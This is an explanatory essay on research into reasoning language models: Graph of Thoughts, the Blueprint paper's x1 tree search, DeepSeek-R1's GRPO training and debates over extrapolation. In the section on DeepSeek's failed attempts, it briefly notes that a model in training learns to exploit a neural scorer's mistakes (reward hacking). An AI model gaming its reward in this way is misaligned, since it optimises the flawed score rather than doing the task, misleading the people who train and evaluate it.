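KGoT's graph is quite unlike GoT's. In GoT, a node is a text the model wrote, and a link shows that the model used one text to write another. In KGoT, a node is usually a person, a video or some other thing in the world, and a link states a fact about it. GoT follows a plan fixed in advance, while KGoT's models decide what to add as they go. In GoT, a bad attempt at sorting gets a low score and the program drops it, but a false fact in KGoT, such as the wrong actor for Gollum, can misdirect every later search. KGoT can check new facts and delete redundant ones,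 and a person can inspect the graph afterwards, which makes such a mistake easier to find but does not prevent it.

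## Reasoning Language Models: A Blueprint, and what came after

*Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025), the third of the group's works, moves from prompting finished models to training models that reason. It divides reasoning models into interchangeable parts and includes a small working example called x1. The group posted the first version on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and a revision in June. Hoefler's publication list still has the paper as a preprint.

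OpenAI's o1 was proprietary, so the group worked from published designs. Most of those combined a language model with tree search in the style of AlphaGo, and the group's x1 does the same. DeepSeek's results soon cast doubt on the choice of tree search.

### The parts of a reasoning model

The Blueprint has four kinds of component:

- **The reasoning scheme** is the shape of the reasoning (a chain, tree or graph, possibly nested) together with a strategy for growing it, such as Monte Carlo Tree Search (MCTS).
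- **Operators** are the actions that a strategy can use. Some change the structure, for example by generating, merging or pruning steps. Others choose where to go next, improve an existing step or score one.
- **Models** are the neural networks that carry out some of the operators. The policy model proposes the next step, and the value model estimates how likely a partial solution is to end well.
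- **Pipelines** connect all this for a purpose, such as answering a question, training a model or producing training data.

GoT fits easily into the blueprint. When it sorts a list, producing five sorted versions of a half-list is the *generate* operator, scoring them is *evaluate*, keeping the best is *select*, merging two halves is *aggregate*, and repairing the result is *refine*. GoT trains no models, so its only pipeline is the one for answering.

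Besta and colleagues now describe GoT's controller as "a separate LLM" that guides the process. This conflicts with the group's earlier paper, in which the controller is a program that follows the user's fixed plan.

The number of methods that fit the Blueprint is weak evidence for it. One operator, restructure, allows any change to the reasoning structure, so it would be hard to invent a method that didn't fit. The scheme is more useful for finding combinations that nobody has tried. One of the group's suggestions is trace-based supervision, which would train a model on the full record of a search, including the points where it backtracked. The group hoped the model would learn to search within its own output, but did not test this.

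### Explicit and implicit reasoning

In an explicit reasoning language model (RLM), a program outside the model stores the reasoning steps and selects which to extend. If a sorting attempt drops a 6, the value model should give it a low score, and the program moves to another branch. An implicit RLM has no such program, so the model has to detect the missing 6 within its own output.

| | GoT | x1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
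|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Structured prompting | Explicit RLM | Implicit RLM |
| Structure | Graph | Tree | Chain |
| What directs the steps | The user's plan | MCTS | The model's own output |
| What is trained | Nothing | Policy and value models | The language model |

Explicit search can also provide training data for an implicit model. Journey Learning, a method the group reviews, flattens a search tree into one long chain that draws on several branches, then trains a model to write such chains directly.

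The group also thinks explicit reasoning is easier to interpret. A stored tree shows which steps the system considered and how it scored them, but the wording of a step doesn't necessarily reveal how the model arrived at it.

### How x1 searches

Both of x1's models start as copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The group trains one copy to write a single reasoning step and stop. The other copy gets extra layers that output a number between −1 and 1 instead of text. To answer a question, x1 repeats three operations:

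1. **Select.** Starting from the question, move down the tree to the most promising step that has no continuations yet.
2. **Expand.** Have the policy model write several possible next steps, and have the value model score each one.
3. **Backpropagate.** Update the scores of all the earlier steps on that path, using an average of their continuations' scores in which often-visited continuations count for more.

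After a set number of rounds, x1 returns the answer at the end of the highest-scoring path.

Selection has to balance high-value steps against rarely visited ones. The program adds a bonus of c√(N − 1)/(1 + n) to each step's value, where N is the parent's visit count, n is the step's own visit count, and c is an adjustable factor. If N is 10 and c is 1, a step with a value of 0.6 and six visits gets a bonus of 3/7, for a total of 1.03. A step with a value of 0.5 and three visits gets a bonus of 3/4, for a total of 1.25, so the search tries the second step next despite its lower value.

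### How x1 learns

In the first of two training phases, the group used the same Llama model to generate solutions to 1,000 competition mathematics questions and inserted a special marker after each step. Training on these solutions teaches the policy model to stop at the marker while changing its style as little as possible.

The value model needs examples of partial solutions with scores attached. To get them, the program completes each partial solution several times and checks the final answers. Suppose it runs four trials, each needing two more steps, and three end correctly. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.75. A discount of 0.9 per remaining step multiplies this by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a value of 0.61. With five steps left and the same success rate, the value would be 0.44, so the discount favours shorter solutions. (x1 itself uses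 a milder discount, between 0.95 and 1, and gives wrong answers −1 instead of 0.)

In the second phase, the two models improve together. The program builds search trees for a set of questions, and a checker with the correct answers replaces the value model's guess at the end of each path. The policy model then trains on the better steps, and the value model trains to predict the scores from the search. The program uses the improved models to build the next round of trees.

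This procedure falls between outcome-based and process-based supervision. Outcome-based supervision only records whether the final answer is right. It needs little annotation, but a solution with nine good steps and an error in the tenth counts as a failure throughout. Process-based supervision labels every step, which shows where a solution went wrong but requires far more annotation. x1 has a score for every step, but it calculates those scores from final answers. Besta and colleagues call reward models trained this way "outcome-driven" and acknowledge that they inherit many weaknesses of outcome-based models. For example, a good step still gets a low score if the model usually fails later on.

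### What the group measured

The paper reports no accuracy results for x1 in its main text or appendices, so it offers no evidence of its own that x1 answers better than plain Llama or that tree search is worth the extra compute. The group presents x1 as a platform for experiments, which doesn't need to set records. But a single comparison with CoT-SC at equal compute would have been more useful to readers than several pages of formulas.

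The group used x1 to examine how certain the model was of each token. One test question was to round the square root of 20 up to a whole number and square the result. At some points in the output, two possible next tokens had almost the same probability. Besta and colleagues suggest that a search should branch at such points and save computation where the model is confident. The idea is sensible, but they illustrate it with a few short outputs and don't check whether it improves answers.

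The most useful measurement in "Reasoning Language Models: A Blueprint" is of how much benchmark scores vary with the number of samples. Hoefler and his colleagues took 1,000 questions with eight sampled answers each, and repeatedly drew smaller sets to see how much the score varied. A test needed at least 500 samples to keep the variation within single-digit percentages. This is consistent with a rough calculation for a model that gets half the questions right, where the 95 per cent margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way on 30 questions and about 4 on 500. AIME has 30 questions. It is an American school mathematics competition that developers often use as a benchmark. The Graph of Thoughts experiments used at most 100 inputs per task.

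### DeepSeek's simpler route

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much simpler way to train a reasoning model, without a search tree or a value model. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from its existing base model, using an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes 16 complete answers. A program rewards each answer for being correct and for keeping its reasoning between the required tags.

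GRPO scores each answer by taking its reward, subtracting the average for its group, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes everything in the right answers more likely, including any poor steps, but over millions of answers it reinforces useful habits more than poor ones.

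During training, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and adding Self-Consistency raised it to 86.7. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although DeepSeek had not shown it examples of either. AIME is far too small a benchmark by the group's standard, but a gain of 62 points is much larger than chance could explain.

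DeepSeek had tried the Blueprint's favoured methods too. In the January 2025 version of the paper, it lists both process rewards and MCTS among its unsuccessful attempts. It found three problems with process rewards:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is right. Automatic labels were not reliable enough, and human labelling does not scale.
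- A model in training learns to exploit a neural scorer's mistakes (reward hacking), and retraining the scorer costs more computing.

DeepSeek's MCTS experiment was close to x1's second phase. DeepSeek had its model mark separate reasoning steps, searched for answers with the help of a value model, and trained both models on the results. But text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node. The search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, and because it guided every step, its errors limited the rest of the process.

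This is strong evidence against making search and step-by-step scoring the default way to train a reasoning model, but weaker evidence that they cannot work. DeepSeek gave no figures for the failed attempts and warned against concluding that the methods could not produce good reasoning models. It also found that process rewards could help pick the best of several answers, and that MCTS could improve answers when paired with a value model trained beforehand. Both use search after training, which is closer to what ToT does.

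In the Blueprint, Besta and colleagues also recommend training on examples before using reinforcement learning, and this advice held up better. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without the examples, and it still learned to reason, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of readable examples.

### The group's later position

In his Paris talk of June 2025, Hoefler presented a language model guided by MCTS as the way to unite language models with reinforcement learning, then called it "extremely expensive", with "up to thousands of inferences per reasoning step". The Blueprint's June revision lists R1 among the implicit models but still recommends process-based evaluation and describes MCTS as the most widely adopted strategy.

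By August 2026, the emphasis had shifted to spreading the training of reasoning models across many processors, which Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*. They concentrate on GRPO and on an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A typical PPO set-up keeps four large models running: the policy, a reward model, a value model (the critic) and a frozen reference copy that stops the policy from drifting too far. GRPO replaces the critic with the group average, which saves a lot of memory.

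Besta and colleagues now write that process-based rewards significantly increase computing costs and are "difficult to train", citing both DeepSeek's paper and their own Blueprint. They still see value in learned scorers and point to studies in which process rewards improved mathematical reasoning. They also defend PPO's critic, which is a value model like the one in x1 but does not guide a tree search. They favor it because it can give credit to individual tokens, while GRPO gives the same credit to a whole answer.

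The 2026 paper is about computing performance, so its choice of algorithms mostly reflects what developers use. It does not test whether PPO or GRPO produces better reasoning than MCTS. Still, if the group had found search worthwhile, it would have had good reason to analyse it, since a search tree with thousands of model calls is an obvious problem for specialists in parallel computing to work on.

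The Blueprint was also meant to narrow the gap between "rich AI" and "poor AI". Its open code may help people learn and experiment, but training leading reasoning models takes millions of GPU-hours, according to the 2026 paper, and a blueprint does not make that much computing affordable.

### Do reasoning models go beyond their training data?

The Blueprint's boldest claim is that ordinary language models interpolate within their training data, while reasoning models can extrapolate beyond it. R1-Zero's improvement seems to support this. But Subbarao Kambhampati, who co-authored the Game of 24 study and peer-reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, offered another explanation in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*. If the right answer is already among the base model's 15 most probable ones, he suggested, training may only move it to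 the top.

R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6 per cent does not show whether training gave the model new abilities. The base model might have solved every problem about one time in six, in which case greater consistency alone could have raised the score. Or it might have solved a sixth of the problems every time and the others never, in which case it must have gained new abilities.

The GRPO formula gives Kambhampati's explanation some support. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same reward for correctness, and the model learns nothing from that question about how to solve it. Each round can therefore only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. But R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds, and a habit it picked up on easier problems, such as checking a result, could later produce its first correct answer to a harder one. Such small changes could add up to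 an ability the base model did not have in any practical sense.

DeepSeek's work with smaller models shows how much the starting point matters. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0 per cent on AIME. A model of the same size that learned from R1's written solutions scored 72.6 per cent. The small model could evidently learn better reasoning from R1 than it could discover through reinforcement learning.

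Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, rejects the idea that language models reason. Højer argues that a language model maps a limited stretch of text to probabilities for the next token, and that what looks like logic is a statistical regularity learned from data. Nothing in the training guarantees that the model will treat two logically equivalent questions alike. This is a fair warning about reliability but a weaker one about extrapolation, because any computer with finite memory can also be described as moving between states with fixed probabilities, and computers can carry out logical procedures.

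The proofs of open mathematical problems that AI systems produced in 2026 are better evidence than AIME scores or definitions. The systems cannot have copied the finished arguments from their training data, because nobody had written them down. In that sense, the Blueprint's claim has held up. The proofs do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed, compared with the base model or the large number of attempts that a computer can make and check.
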